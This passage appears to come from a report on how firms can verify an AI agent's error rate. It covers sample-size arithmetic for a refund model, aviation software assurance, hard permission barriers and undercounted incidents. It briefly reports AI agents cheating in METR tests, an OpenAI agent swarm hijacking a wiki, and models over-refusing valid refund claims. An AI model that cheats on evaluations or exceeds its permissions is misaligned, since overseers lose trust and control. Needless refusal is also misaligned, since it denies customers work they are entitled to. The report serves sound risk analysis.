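A refund firm can verify a modest error limit this way. Suppose it will accept at most one wrong payment above $1,000 per 1,000 requests. It needs about 3,000 representative requests without such an error, which would take nine days to arrive at 10,000 requests a month. If one error occurs, it needs about 4,700 requests in total. But verifying a limit of one in a million would take 3 million requests, or 25 years.

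Aircraft makers calculate a whole system's failure rate from the rates of its parts instead of testing for 342,000 years. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Under DO-178C, the main aviation standard for software, engineers provide evidence of how they built and tested the program instead of relying on a measured failure rate. This evidence includes links from each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and engineers provide more of it when a failure would do more harm.

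Neither method is easy to apply to a language model. Two models often fail on the same requests, so multiplying their failure rates gives far too low an estimate of how often both fail. And developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so nobody can link each requirement to a particular part of the network.

Direct testing is also harder than the refund calculation suggests. It covers only the conditions in the sample, and the firm has to start again whenever the model changes. To be 95% confident that drastic change spoils no more than one month in twenty, the firm would need 59 good months in a row, which is longer than most commercial models stay available.

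A deployer can instead apply the strict limit to a simpler part of the system. A cap on payments, for example, is ordinary code that is easy to test thoroughly, whatever the model does. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used such barriers, including read-only access and permissions that matched the user's. However, a barrier stops only the harms that someone thought to block. The gym assistant would have needed a rule against changing other customers' bookings.

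### What the record leaves out

Published incidents are a poor sample of failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may only reflect how much each company published, because METR searched for incidents that someone had described in enough detail. METR also judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but listed only the most interesting.

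Companies may also disclose failures late or not at all. OpenAI released the first six reports under its new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Earlier that month, Nolan (2026) wrote that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, and that OpenAI had confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The true number of failures is therefore probably higher than the published number.

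The benefits that cautious deployers miss are even less visible. Suppose 100 firms face case B with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and all of them could survive a bad month. If they all use Model C for a year, they will have about 120 monthly losses of $80,000 between them, and some of those losses will probably reach the news. But each firm will earn $216,000 more on average than with Model S. If they all choose Model S, they give up $21.6 million in total, and no journalist or incident database will record it.

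Disasters that a cautious choice prevented are also missing from the record. If drastic change had a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1, with state 2 still at 0.2, Model S would earn $12,000 a month more on average, but the firms that chose it would have no event to cite as evidence. The pneumonia project is a rare exception, because a readable model happened to reveal the danger in advance.

Weaker models also tend to do harm in smaller amounts. A model that refuses valid claims, or passes so many requests to the clerks that they fall behind, may annoy thousands of customers without causing what people would call an incident. Surveys can detect some of this harm. In Anthropic's interviews, 11.7% of people worried that AI was too restricted, for example because it blocked legitimate uses.

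The refund firm can collect some of the missing evidence itself. While Model S handles refund requests, Model C can process the same requests without paying anyone, and clerks can review a random sample of the cases where the two disagree. After a few months, the firm would know roughly how much Model S costs it in ordinary conditions. It still wouldn't know how customers would respond to Model C, or how quickly fraudsters would find its weaknesses once it could pay refunds.
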